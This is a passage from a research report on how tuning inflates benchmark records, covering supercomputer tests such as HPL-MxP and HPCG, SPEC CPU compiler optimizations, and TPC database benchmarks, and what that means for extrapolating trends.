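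El Capitan, at Livermore, provides another check on Linpack. The June 2026 TOP500 page lists it at 1.809 exaflops in the main table, but the page's HPL-MxP table still shows an older Linpack score of 1.742 exaflops, with fewer processor cores. The score rose 3.8% with 2.7% more cores, so performance per core rose about 1%.

### What a trend line would have predicted

In the two years to June 2021, the HPL-AI record rose from Summit's 445 petaflops to about 2,000 for Fugaku, or 2.1-fold a year. A forecaster who extended that growth rate to June 2026 would have predicted about 86,000 petaflops. The actual record was 16,700, set by El Capitan, so the forecast would have been about five times too high.

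The age of the test explains only part of this error. The Linpack record rose from 148.6 to 442 petaflops over the same two years, because Fugaku was a much larger step than usual. A line through those two scores is too high by a factor of three in June 2026. The remaining factor of about 1.7 is specific to HPL-AI.

The effect of tuning may be larger than 1.7, since hardware trends were also pushing up the later HPL-MxP scores. Dongarra and Luszczek note that computing with numbers that use fewer bits has become a new way to gain speed as Moore's law fades, and that one recent generation of Nvidia chips is slower than its predecessor at 64-bit arithmetic. A Japanese system built from those chips scores 24.4 times as high on HPL-MxP as on Linpack.

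Summit's scores also don't follow the smooth curve in this report's model of tuning, where the biggest gains come first. The score rose 24% between the first two results, then 109%, then 23%. Progress seems to have depended on when a skilled team started working on the problem. A forecaster who saw only the first two results could have concluded that tuning was nearly finished, even though the score more than doubled with the next result.

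### MLPerf HPC and the comparison with Moore's law

MLPerf HPC measures how long a supercomputer takes to train a scientific AI model to a fixed quality. The industry group MLCommons ran the first round in 2020 and the second in 2021. An article on BINUS's site calls the first "basically a warmup round". The best results in the second round were four to seven times better than those in the first.

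That is a faster rise than Summit's, but the hardware was not fixed. Participants could use whatever portion of a machine gave the shortest time, and the article's examples range from 129 to 2,048 GPUs. A centre could therefore improve its result with better software, newer chips or more chips. The four- to sevenfold figure combines all three effects and also depends on which centres took part.

A sevenfold gain like this does not show that hardware improved sevenfold, because the MLPerf HPC results are for whole systems of any size, running software that people were still learning to write. The gain is therefore not directly comparable with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a single chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold in one year.

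Summit's HPL-AI score rose 3.2-fold over the 29 months of its results, with the same chips. That is faster than Moore's law, which would give a 2.3-fold increase in transistors per chip over the same period. Unlike Moore's law, which has held up for decades, a gain from fixing slow software can happen only once.

### HPCG, a possible exception

HPCG also solves equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the program does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (2023) describes it as a test of memory bandwidth and of how quickly all the nodes can combine their results. Fugaku's HPCG score is 3.6% of its Linpack score, and Frontier's is 1%.

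Such a test should see less tuning because memory limits how fast the program can run. If a program does two operations on each 8-byte number it reads from memory, it can do only a quarter of an operation for each byte the memory delivers, however clever the arithmetic or fast the processor. In Linpack, by contrast, a good program can keep a block of numbers close to the processor and use each one many times before fetching the next block. Once an HPCG program keeps the memory fully busy, the main way left to speed it up is to fetch less data.

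Fugaku's HPCG scores fit the early climb so far. TOP500's *HPCG* (2020) reports that Fugaku's team raised the machine's score to 16.0 petaflops in November 2020, in its first year on the lists. TOP500 (2021) and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) both list it at 16,004.5 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop). The Russian trade publication Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) still gives 16 petaflops that November. Over roughly the same period, software work doubled Fugaku's Graph500 score.

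Summit's HPCG score was 2.93 petaflops in both November 2020 and November 2021, while its HPL-AI score more than doubled. Frontier's history is less clear, because OLCF's 2022 article gives it 16 petaflops and second place behind Fugaku, but TOP500 lists 14.05 in 2026. The 16 is probably an error, since it is Fugaku's score. If Frontier scored 14.05 from the start, its HPCG score hasn't changed either, though it has improved on both of the other tests.

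Two points weaken the case for treating Fugaku's flat HPCG score as an exception. The score may be unchanged only because nobody submitted a better run. HPCG was also about six years old by 2020. HPCG (2025) counts the November 2025 list as its 24th, which at two lists a year puts the first in mid-2014. The flat score could therefore reflect six years of earlier learning on other machines as much as the limit set by memory.

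HPG-MxP, a newer relative of HPCG, suggests that the first programs written for a memory-limited test can score well below the limit set by memory speed. It is to HPCG roughly what HPL-MxP is to Linpack, and its rules allow shorter numbers, which need less memory traffic. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) presents a program that runs much faster than the sample code on large GPU machines, and finds a larger benefit from mixing 32-bit and 64-bit numbers than earlier work had.

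In the table below, a test's age is the time from its introduction to the start of the period. Aurora's figures are per node because its runs used different numbers of nodes.

| Test | Age | Machine | Gain on fixed hardware | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-AI | new | Summit | 3.2-fold | June 2019 to Nov. 2021 |
| HPL-MxP | 3 years | Frontier | about 15% | May to Nov. 2022 |
| HPL-MxP | 5 years | Aurora | 6.7% | May to Nov. 2024 |
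| MLPerf HPC | new | various | unknown (4- to 7-fold with hardware changes) | 2020 to 2021 |
| HPCG | 6 years | Fugaku | none | Nov. 2020 to Nov. 2026 |
| Linpack | 40 years | Summit | none | June 2019 to Nov. 2021 |
| Linpack | 44 years | Aurora | 1.9% | Nov. 2023 to May 2024 |

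## What do SPEC processor scores show about tuning to a test?

SPEC scores, a standard measure of processor speed, have jumped several times because compilers got much better at a single program in the test. Some of these jumps came years after the test's release, so an old benchmark isn't necessarily safe to extrapolate from. The four cases below added between 9% and 27% to the overall score, far less than the early gains on Graph500.

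### From run times to a score

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit founded in 1988, whose members include AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia. Its processor tests are suites of programs, mostly adapted from real applications such as a chess engine, a weather model and a Python interpreter. SPEC supplies the source code and rarely lets testers change it, but they can choose the compiler, the software that translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. A better translation runs faster on the same chip, so the score depends on the compiler as well as the processor and memory, as SPEC intends.

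Each program's result is a ratio: the time it took on a fixed reference machine divided by the time on the system under test. In one of SPEC's examples, the reference machine needed 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays the board game Othello. The tested system needed 2,956 seconds, so it scored 12.7. For "rate" scores, which measure throughput, the tester runs many copies at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ratios r for the n programs in the suite:

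score = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Making one program k times faster therefore multiplies the overall score by k^(1/n), whichever program it is.

SPEC publishes two kinds of result because compilers have hundreds of settings. For a "base" score, the tester compiles all the programs in a suite with a common set of optimizations. For an optional "peak" score, the tester can choose settings for each program separately.

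### matrix300

SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices (grids of numbers) and spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, this led several companies to buy or develop special compiler technology for matrix300.

The technique was blocking, which good Linpack programs also use. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, so the same numbers are needed many times. A 300 by 300 matrix of 64-bit numbers takes up 720 kilobytes, too much for a typical cache of the time (the small, fast memory next to the processor), and a simple program has to keep fetching the numbers from slow main memory. With blocking, the compiler rearranges the loops, without changing the arithmetic, so that the program does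 more with each block of numbers while it is in the cache.

SPEC reports from late 1991 compare two compilers on the same IBM workstation. The enhanced compiler made the matrix300 program more than nine times faster, so it ran 729.8 times as fast as on the reference machine, a VAX-11/780 from the 1970s. Another program built around matrix operations, nasa7, also improved. The other eight programs barely changed, and no program except matrix300 ran much more than 140 times as fast as on the VAX. The tester also used special compiler settings for matrix300 and nasa7 but not for the others.

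A ninefold gain on one program in ten multiplies the geometric mean by 9^(1/10), or 1.25, so the overall score rose by about 25% even before counting nasa7. The geometric mean limited the distortion, since an ordinary average of ten equal ratios would have risen by 80%. But 25% still overstated the gain for almost any user. Someone who spent equal time on each of the ten programs would finish them all in 91% of the time, a speed-up of 10%. Someone whose work resembled the other eight programs would gain almost nothing.

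SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite. It had chosen the program to exercise the memory system, but after blocking, the program hardly used main memory.

### Compiler settings in the 1990s

By late 1993, critics complained that vendors were tuning compiler settings excessively. One vendor set 18 parameters for one program in the 1992 suite and used a different combination for each of the suite's 20 programs. Some settings let the compiler make assumptions that could make other programs crash or give wrong answers. Some vendors also converted 32-bit numbers to 64-bit ones because their chips handled the longer numbers faster, although a customer with large arrays would have had to buy extra memory to do the same. Most customers only turned on general optimization and got none of these gains. The critics wanted a common set of options for all programs and a separate category for unrestricted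 tuning, which is essentially how base and peak scores now work.

Common settings don't help if the compiler contains code aimed at the test. John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, described a range of practices in a series of online posts, beginning with *gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995). Using benchmarks to find places where a compiler generates poor code is near the acceptable end of that range. Everybody does it, and it can help other programs. A Fortran compiler near the other end searched its input for "DONGARRA", the name of Linpack's author, and produced perfect code for Linpack if it found the name.

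Mashey distinguished the compiler work on matrix300 from that on eqntott, a program in the 1992 suite. He considered blocking a fundamental compiler improvement that happened to ruin matrix300 as a benchmark. For eqntott, he said, compiler writers had targeted a few lines of code and raised the overall integer score by 20%. That score was the geometric mean of results for six programs, so eqntott itself must have become about three times faster (1.2⁶ is 2.99).

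Cliff Click replied that the idea behind the eqntott gain, processing several small numbers in one operation, was exactly right for tasks such as filtering images. Mashey had no objection to a general version, but everything he had seen suggested that compilers were built to recognize eqntott's code very precisely. Click agreed that compilers usually applied the optimization only to very close matches. Intel's version contained a bug that could make the program leave a loop too early. SPEC checks each program's answers, but the faulty code still gave the right answer on the official input data.

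### libquantum

The 2006 suite included libquantum, a program that simulates a quantum computer. SPEC's *462.libquantum* explains that it contains a version of Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers. Much of its computation happens in one inner loop that compilers can optimize. *CPU DB*, a study of processor history by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), found that libquantum scores on one generation of Intel processors had risen 18-fold with no change in the hardware.

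The integer suite had 12 programs, so an 18-fold gain on one raises the overall score by 27%. The chart runs from 2008 to 2012, when the suite was two to six years old.

Some of the gains in SPEC scores from this period may have come from additional processor cores. Danowitz and colleagues warn that testers often turned on automatic parallelization, which lets the compiler split one program across several cores. A score that seemed to measure a single core could therefore reflect the combined speed of several. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, found that libquantum was more sensitive to the number of cores than other programs in the suite.

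Wang and colleagues also ran a regression in which scores with automatic parallelization are about nine times as high as those without. Much of that difference probably comes from newer machines rather than from the setting, because the setting became nearly universal on later machines and the regression includes the number of cores but not the date.

There is little sign that ordinary programs gained as much as libquantum. Wang and colleagues found no other program with a comparable influence on the overall score, and suggest that SPEC probably left libquantum out of the 2017 suite for this reason. They also found that libquantum had little effect on the rankings, and that machines with high libquantum scores were not necessarily near the top. If most testers use the same compiler improvement, someone choosing between two servers may lose very little. The problem is bigger for a forecaster,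 because scores rise across the whole record. In Wang and colleagues' fitted trend, scores doubled in 45 months around 2010, and at that rate a 27% increase is about 16 months of progress.

### The 2024 notice on Intel's compiler

In February 2024, SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 results from its 2017 suite, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The notice concerned xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into HTML and other formats. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of the program's code and data to make an optimization with "narrow applicability", according to the notice quoted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). SPEC said it would publish no more results that used this optimization,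 but left the old ones in its database.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a flagged result with one from a newer Intel chip and a compiler without the optimization. Both systems had two 60-core processors with almost identical cores, but the newer chip ran at higher clock speeds. The newer system was faster on nine of the ten integer programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. That slowdown is hard to explain except by the compiler, although the comparison did not rerun the tests on the same system.

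The news site Phoronix estimated that the optimization could add 9% to the overall integer score, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the score covers ten programs, that would mean xalancbmk alone became about 2.4 times as fast. Wang and colleagues' trend gives a doubling time of 66 months for 2020, and at that rate a 9% gain equals about eight months of progress. SPEC's wording implies that ordinary programs gained little or nothing.

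A forecaster would have had trouble spotting this tuning in the scores. Matrix300 scored far above the other programs in its suite, but in one flagged result from SPEC (2023), xalancbmk scored 604 while the other programs ranged from 209 to 801, with three scoring higher than xalancbmk.

A trend line that runs from before 2022 to the flagged results is too steep. If it instead starts at the flagged results and runs to the next generation of chips, it is too flat, because the later scores lost the gain on xalancbmk.

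### Age and the size of the gains

| Program | Suite | Suite's age when the gain appeared | Gain on the program | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matrix300 | 1989 | 2 years | over 9-fold | about 25% |
| eqntott | 1992 | up to 4 years | about 3-fold (implied) | 20% |
| libquantum | 2006 | 2 to 6 years | 18-fold | about 27% |
| xalancbmk | 2017 | about 5 years | about 2.4-fold (implied) | up to 9% |

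Graph500's record gained most from tuning in its first two years, as this report's model of tuning predicts. The SPEC gains instead depended on when a compiler team found a way to transform one program, which could happen at any point in a suite's life. A forecaster who had discarded the first two years of the 2017 suite's results as immature would still have included the flagged Intel scores.

But the gains were small. A 27% increase is about a third of a doubling, whereas tuning added at least six doublings to the Graph500 record. One reason is that the geometric mean spreads a jump in one program over the whole suite. Another is probably experience, since programmers had been writing compilers for decades when SPEC began, while few people had tried to search a huge graph across thousands of nodes.

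There may have been more tuning than these four cases show. People noticed each one because a single program's score changed a great deal. If compiler writers had gained 2% on each of ten programs by studying the suite, the overall score would have risen by 2% and nothing would have looked odd.

### What ordinary users gained

Some of the compiler work that SPEC prompted was useful beyond the benchmark. Mashey thought standard benchmarks do good when they lead compiler writers to find optimizations that work for a broad range of programs, and he conjectured that SPEC had encouraged better compilers. He was comparing SPEC with the small artificial tests of the 1980s, such as Dhrystone. One compiler produced Dhrystone scores 30% to 40% higher than expected, mainly by copying one 30-character string very quickly.

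In *SPEC CPU2000*, Henning (2000) describes how a face-recognition program exposed bugs in many Fortran 90 compilers while SPEC's members were preparing the suite. SPEC reports that testing for its 2026 suite led to fixes and improvements to the original open-source programs, which their developers often adopted. Such bug fixes benefit people who never look at a SPEC score, but they don't show how much faster ordinary software became.

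Blocking is the best example of a compiler change that produced a real speed gain. It could help anyone multiplying large matrices, so for that work it was a catch-up gain. For most other work, the rise in the overall score was closer to a test-only gain. How much of the rise a forecast should count depends on how much of the work being forecast resembles the program that improved.

### Replacing the suite

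SPEC's main remedy is to retire a suite and release another. Tricks that worked on the old programs then stop helping, unless they are general enough to work on the new ones too. Of the 26 programs in the 2000 suite, 19 were new to SPEC's processor suites. Henning lists reasons members might vote against a candidate program, including that it was only a fragment of an application or that SPEC had used it before with much the same workload. Many members work for competing companies and could be tempted to vote for programs that suit their own products, but Henning argues that they can't know how a candidate will run on a rival's unreleased chips.

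When SPEC replaces a benchmark suite, the series of scores breaks, because the new suite uses different programs and a different reference machine. SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores to 2026 scores and says the correlation between them is far from perfect. Anyone who wants a long trend has to link scores from different suites.

Danowitz and colleagues used the usual method, which relies on systems with scores on both suites. They divided each system's new score by its old one and took the geometric mean of these ratios. They then multiplied every old score by this mean to put it on the new scale.

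Wang and colleagues compared the constant factor with a regression that lets the ratio vary with the old score and with features of the system, such as its clock speed and number of cores. They tested how much of the variation in new scores each method could predict:

| Suites joined | Regression (R²) | Constant factor (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| 2000 to 2006 | 0.738 | 0.697 |
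| 2006 to 2017 | 0.802 | 0.825 |

The regression did better on the first two joins and slightly worse on the third. Wang and colleagues chose the constant factor because the improvement wasn't worth the extra work.

Neither method removes tuning from the long-run trend. Suppose machine A scores 10 on a suite when it is new. Six years later, machine B is twice as fast, but tuning has added 25% to scores on that suite, so B scores 25 instead of 20. B scores 5 on the replacement suite. The conversion factor is 5/25, or 0.2, which turns A's score into 2. The joined series rises from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, although B is only twice as fast as A. The conversion keeps the tuning gain in the trend, even though later scores on the replacement suite exclude it.

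This error compounds with each suite. If tuning had added 25% over the life of each of the four suites from 1995 to 2017, the joined series would overstate growth by a factor of 2.4, or 1.3 doublings. The trend fitted by Wang and colleagues rises by ten doublings between April 1996 and October 2020, so an error of that size would be noticeable but would account for only a small part of the rise. They acknowledge that their results combine software and hardware improvements. Forecasters who join AI benchmarks on one scale can run into the same problem.

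Running an old suite on a new machine avoids the conversion. In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, Henning (2021) ran the 1989 suite on one core of a modern Intel server chip and estimated a score of 17,826. A workstation from 1989 had scored just over 10, so speed had doubled roughly every three years. But this comparison is also flawed, because Henning had to alter some of the code to make it run, and several of the 1989 programs read no input files. When a compiler already has all of a program's data, it can calculate some of the results in advance, and in the extreme case the program only has to print the answer.

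### SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC (2026) announced its latest suites on 5 May 2026, almost nine years after the 2017 ones. They contain 52 benchmarks, up from 43, with more than twice as much source code. SPEC's committee considered more than 70 applications and chose 38, some of which appear in two versions. The programs it kept from 2017 have new workloads, newer source code or both. SPEC also added a reporting category for open-source compilers, to encourage results with compilers that many people use.

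SPEC retired its 2017 suites on 17 November 2026. For the three months before that, it required anyone submitting a 2017 result to include a 2026 result. The paired scores should help link the two series, but submitters had had nine years to tune for the old suites and only a few months to tune for the new ones.

One of the new programs, SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, combines Graph500's breadth-first search with a second algorithm for finding shortest paths. Much of the early rise on the Graph500 list came from people writing better programs. SPEC's testers can't rewrite the program, so their gains must come from the hardware, the compiler and its settings.

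Settings can still make a large difference. Within three weeks of the launch, jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) reported that one compiler option cut the time for Stockfish, a chess engine, from 196 seconds to 105. The option lets the compiler use every instruction the processor supports. Stockfish's score rose from 6.4 to 12, which alone would add about 4.6% to the overall score for a suite of 14 programs. This looks like a catch-up gain, since people who play chess with Stockfish could turn on the same option.

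The 2026 rules also define and ban "benchmark specials", much as the council behind the main database benchmarks bans test-only features. A special is an optimization so narrowly tuned to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independent, real-world code. A compiler may not recognize a benchmark by its name, contain parts of its source code or rely on information that could only have come from the benchmark. The rules still allow searching for the best combination of compiler settings.

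A vendor can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, measured by the median of ten runs with and without it. If there is also evidence that the optimization is a special, SPEC weighs further criteria, such as whether it works on a broad class of programs.

The 1.75% test would probably catch an optimization that worked only on xalancbmk. It would not have caught blocking, which added 25% to the 1989 suite's score while doing almost nothing for eight of its ten programs, because blocking also speeds up plenty of real code. The rule tests whether an optimization helps real software at all, but a forecaster needs to know whether it helps real software as much as it helps the score.

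## What do database benchmark records show?

Database records also rose much faster at first than the systems improved. On TPC-A, an early standard test of how quickly computers handle bank transactions, the top score rose 112-fold in about four years. The council that ran the test later wrote in a published history that real performance had not risen nearly that much. The distortion faded over a longer period. For 18 years, throughput per processor on a later test, TPC-C, stayed close to Moore's law.

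### What the TPC measures

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a group of computer and database companies founded in 1988. In its first tests, including TPC-A, each transaction is a bank deposit or withdrawal. The system updates the balances of one account, one teller and one branch, then adds a line to a history table. The TPC-A score is the number of transactions per second (tps) that a complete system handles, and vendors must also publish the price per tps.

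The benchmark's rules require a faster system to serve more simulated terminals and hold more accounts, and 90% of transactions must finish within two seconds. Gray and Levine (2005), in *Thousands of DebitCredit Transactions-Per-Second*, showed how much such rules matter by ignoring some of them. They ran over 8,300 transactions per second on a laptop, using a database of 10 million accounts held entirely in memory. Gray and Levine called the result "bogus", since the rules would have required 830 million accounts at that speed.

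According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), a vendor can spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on TPC tests. It can then advertise its score and compare it with its rivals' scores, in a market worth billions of dollars a year. Before the TPC existed, vendors published scores on informal versions of the bank test and often left out the hardest requirements, so few people believed the results.

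### Four causes of a 112-fold rise

The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second (tps), and the highest ever was 3,692. The record grew about 3.3-fold a year. TPC-B used the same transaction without the network and terminals. Its results started about a year later at 103 tps and peaked at 2,025, a 19-fold rise by Shanley's count.

Shanley asked whether real systems had improved as much as the top TPC-A score, and answered that they had not. The history gives four causes for the rise:

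- Companies usually run the first test for bragging rights, and the results are "grossly unoptimized" compared with later ones.
- Hardware and software really did get faster.
- Vendors fixed performance bugs that the benchmark had exposed.
- Vendors learned from each other how best to run the test.

Improvements that follow a poor first run or come from shared know-how are tuning effects, since neither requires a better system. Bug fixes are harder to classify because customers also get the faster software, but each fix raises performance only once.

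Shanley doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, and this can't be worked out from the scores alone, but the prices help. At $25,500 per tps, the first system cost about $840,000. At $4,873 per tps, the record system cost about $18 million, or 21 times as much. Of the 6.8 doublings in speed between the two systems, 4.4 came with a higher total price and only 2.4 came from more transactions per dollar. This split is rough because a system that costs twice as much may be less than twice as fast. Vendors also manipulated prices. Prickett Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, recalls that they created special low-cost terminals when the early rules made them include terminals in the price.

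The first score was also far below what existing systems could do. Gray and Levine report that a $10 million system from the computer maker Tandem handled 208 tps in about 1988, and that several database systems had reached 1,000 tps by early 1990. Those runs did not follow TPC-A's rules, so the results are only roughly comparable. But if 1,000 tps was possible when TPC-A began, almost five of the 6.8 doublings could have come from existing large systems joining the list, as happened when existing supercomputers joined Graph500.

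Software alone also made a large difference. *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (Levine, 1992) reports that the same model of VAX computer went from 153 to 315 tps on TPC-B when Oracle's database was upgraded from version 6 to version 7. Berenson (1993), who worked at Oracle's rival DEC, estimated that competition on TPC-A and TPC-B had made simple queries, recovery from failures and disk access ten times as efficient since 1987. Berenson thought nearly every customer had benefited, but that the benefits were coming to an end by 1993. Berenson wanted the council to retire both tests because further tuning would no longer show useful differences between products or predict how customers' own programs would run.

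### The dispute over discrete transactions

Some of the VAX's gain probably came from ordinary improvements to Oracle's software, and some from a faster way to look up accounts. Levine, who worked at Tandem, was more interested in a new feature called discrete transactions.

Oracle's database normally keeps the old version of any data that a transaction changes, so a long query that is already running can still get a consistent answer. A discrete transaction doesn't keep the old version. It holds its changes in memory until the end and writes them all at once, which is faster, but a long query that needs the old data fails with an error. Discrete transactions also can't span several databases or read their own changes, so Oracle's testers had to use a workaround to report an account's new balance, as TPC-A requires.

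In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding the feature solely to raise its TPC-A scores. According to Tech Monitor, Standish argued that the feature bypassed many of the database's safeguards and kept just enough to pass the test. Very few customers, if any, could use it in their own applications.

Oracle rejected the charge and accused Standish of defamation. The company had followed the written rules, which didn't mention special features for benchmarks, and it said the feature was meant for customers who specialised in processing transactions. Oracle's manual had described the feature as suitable for only a limited subset of transactions. Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem was financing Standish.

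Berenson, though a competitor, agreed that Oracle's results were valid. Several parties had searched for a violation, and the council had rejected the one formal challenge. Berenson also doubted that anyone could define a "benchmark special" objectively. It was unclear, for example, whether a vendor would have to find customers who used the feature, and whether one would be enough or ten. DEC's own database had tuning features that helped only some applications. In a later post, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating*, Berenson recalled that DEC had nevertheless pushed hard for a ban because its engineers couldn't think of any real application for Oracle's feature.

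The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) banned "benchmark specials" in September 1993. The ban covers anything whose main purpose is to raise TPC scores "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". It took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 without testing its discrete transactions feature against the rule, and the council never ruled on whether the feature was a benchmark special. Discrete transactions probably accounted for only part of the doubling in Oracle's score on the VAX, since other things had changed too.

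From late 1993, the council also required a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Until then, rivals could challenge a result only after the vendor had announced it, and a withdrawal came too late to undo the publicity.

### How precomputed answers overturned TPC-D

TPC-D tested how quickly a database could answer 17 complex business questions, or queries. Vendors knew the queries in advance, so they could have the database calculate summary tables, called materialized views, beforehand and look up the answers. This technique undermined the benchmark, and audits did not prevent it because the rules allowed it.

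Four results on Sun's Starfire server show the effect. All used 64 processors and a terabyte of data:

| Result | Database | Processor speed | Query 5 | Loading time | Power score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | Oracle8 | 336 MHz | 1,315.5 seconds | 27 hours | 8,871 |
| November 1998 | Oracle8i | 336 MHz | 71 seconds | – | 27,024 |
| January 1999 | Oracle8i | 400 MHz | 4.3 seconds | 38 hours | 70,344 |
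| February 1999 | Oracle8i | 400 MHz | 0.7 seconds | 47 hours | 121,825 |

The April figures come from TPC's *Sun Starfire Ultra Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8* (1998). The January figures come from TPC's *Sun Starfire Enterprise 10000 using Oracle8i* (1999), and TPC published the February figures under the same title. The November score comes from Oracle FAQ (1999), and the query 5 time comes from ESJ's *A Benchmark Battle Broadens* (1999).

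The power score rose 13.7-fold in ten months, while the processors' clock speed rose 19%. The score depends on the geometric mean of the times for 17 queries and two rounds of updates. By February, five queries that had taken between 80 seconds and an hour each finished in under a second. Those five account for roughly a sixfold rise in the score. The total time for all the queries and updates fell only by a factor of 2.9.

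The last two runs were less than four weeks apart and used the same processors and memory, yet the score rose 73%. Almost all of the increase came from three queries, one of which went from 94.7 seconds to 0.5. The database version had changed slightly. The later system also stored its data without RAID, a safeguard against disk failure, which may explain why its updates were faster.

According to Oracle FAQ (2000), Microsoft, whose database lacked materialized views, complained that precomputing made loading much slower and that TPC-D didn't count loading time. Loading did take 20 hours longer in February than in April, but a full run of queries and updates took about three hours less. If precomputing caused all the extra loading time, a customer would have to repeat the run about seven times to save time overall.

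A company that needs the same report every morning would easily pass that point and get a real speed-up, and IBM, Oracle and later Microsoft all sold the feature. Mike Schiff, an analyst quoted in ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999), thought materialized views were great for people who know their queries in advance but no help to people who keep asking new questions, the users TPC-D was supposed to represent. As with matrix300 in SPEC's 1989 suite, a useful technique had ruined the test as a measure of most other work.

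A public contest over query 5 made the problem obvious. In November 1998 Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, offered $1 million to anyone who could make Microsoft's database run the query even 1% as fast as Oracle's, which took 71 seconds. IBM, which the offer hadn't targeted, then ran the query in under a second. Microsoft (1999) announced that it had used a separate data-analysis product to solve "the same business problem" on a system that cost $600,000, compared with $10 million for Oracle's. Oracle's terms had required a complete, audited TPC-D run.

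The council declared TPC-D obsolete on 6 April 1999, less than two months after the February result. Nambiar and Poess write in *The Making of TPC-DS* that the council had decided the test was "effectively broken". The council split TPC-D into TPC-H, which doesn't let testers use knowledge of the queries, and TPC-R, which did. Vendors ignored TPC-R, and the council dropped it in 2006. Nambiar and Poess add that engineers could still tune their software to TPC-H's queries because there were few distinct ones.

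The jump came late in TPC-D's life, with the November 1998 score, almost three years after the benchmark's first result in December 1995. As with SPEC's 2017 suite, ignoring the first two years of results would not have removed the distortion. On a smaller, 100-gigabyte version of the benchmark, the price per unit of performance had already fallen from $52,170 to $1,877 by early 1998. A year later it was $182, according to TPC's *Sun Enterprise 3500 using Oracle8i* (1999).

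### Three years of learning on TPC-C

TPC-C replaced the single bank transaction with several kinds of business transaction on a more complex database. Its record rose even faster than TPC-A's, from 54 transactions per minute in September 1992 to 52,871 by January 1998, which is 979-fold overall, or 3.6-fold a year. Shanley attributes the increase to real improvements and to growing knowledge of how to run the test.

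Larger systems again explain much of the rise in record performance. Shanley gives the first system's price as $188,562 per transaction per minute, but at that rate a very slow machine would have cost $10 million in total. The figure is probably the price of the whole system, or about $3,500 per transaction per minute. Gray and Levine put early systems at $2,000. The 1998 record system cost $135 per transaction per minute, or about $7 million in total. If $188,562 was the first system's full price, the price of the record system rose 38-fold and performance per dollar rose 26-fold.

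*A "Measure of Transaction Processing" 20 Years Later* (Gray, 2005) provides the clearest evidence of learning. Gray, a Microsoft researcher, took ten years of TPC-C results for Microsoft's SQL Server and divided throughput by the processors' clock speed. This removes the gain from faster clocks, but not the gains from better processor designs or more memory. Throughput per megahertz rose steeply for three years, then declined gradually from 1998. It recovered to about 10 transactions per minute per megahertz in 2003 and 2004, when larger caches and 64-bit addressing gave the software faster access to more data.

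The steep climb must have started in about 1995, when TPC-C was already more than two years old. *Transaction Performance vs. Moore's Law* (Poess and Nambiar, 2010) places the first Windows result at about the same time, and SQL Server ran only on Windows. So Microsoft seems to have spent the three years learning the test, starting when it joined. Japan's K computer and Nvidia's graphics processors were similarly late to start on Graph500. The average time submitters have worked on a benchmark may predict tuning better than the benchmark's age.

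### Why the sorting records slowed

Growth in Gray's sorting records also slowed, but benchmark age is a poor explanation. The fastest sorting speed, in records per second, doubled every year from 1985 to 2000. Over the next five years it rose only 2.4-fold, or about 20% a year. A forecaster in 2000 who extended the doubling would have predicted a 32-fold increase by 2005, about 13 times the actual increase.

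People had fifteen years to learn the test, but Gray also names other causes of the growth. Part of the early growth came from using far more hardware. The record system of 2000 had 1,962 processors and 2,168 disks, and it is hard to keep expanding like that. Software also improved. A minicomputer in the 1980s sorted about 200 records per second per processor, while AlphaSort, a 1994 program that made careful use of the processor's cache, sorted 111,000. By 2005 the figure had risen only to 280,000, and Gray guessed that slow improvement in memory limited further gains.

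The amount sorted per dollar grew much more steadily, at about 68% a year throughout the 20 years. Fitting a trend line to that series would have avoided the error of extrapolating the growth in machine size.

The TPC bans benchmark specials, which are programs built for the benchmark, but the sorting contests give them a separate category from commercial software. Forecasters can therefore compare the two categories in the sorting records, whereas the TPC's records contain only the results allowed under its ban.

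### Eighteen years close to Moore's law

Poess and Nambiar compared TPC-C with Moore's law from 1993 to 2010. For each year they averaged throughput per processor across the published results, more than 750 in all. They concluded that the improvement was "remarkably similar to Moore's Law". Gray and Levine had found much the same for price, with transactions per dollar rising 58% a year for 15 years across TPC-A and TPC-C.

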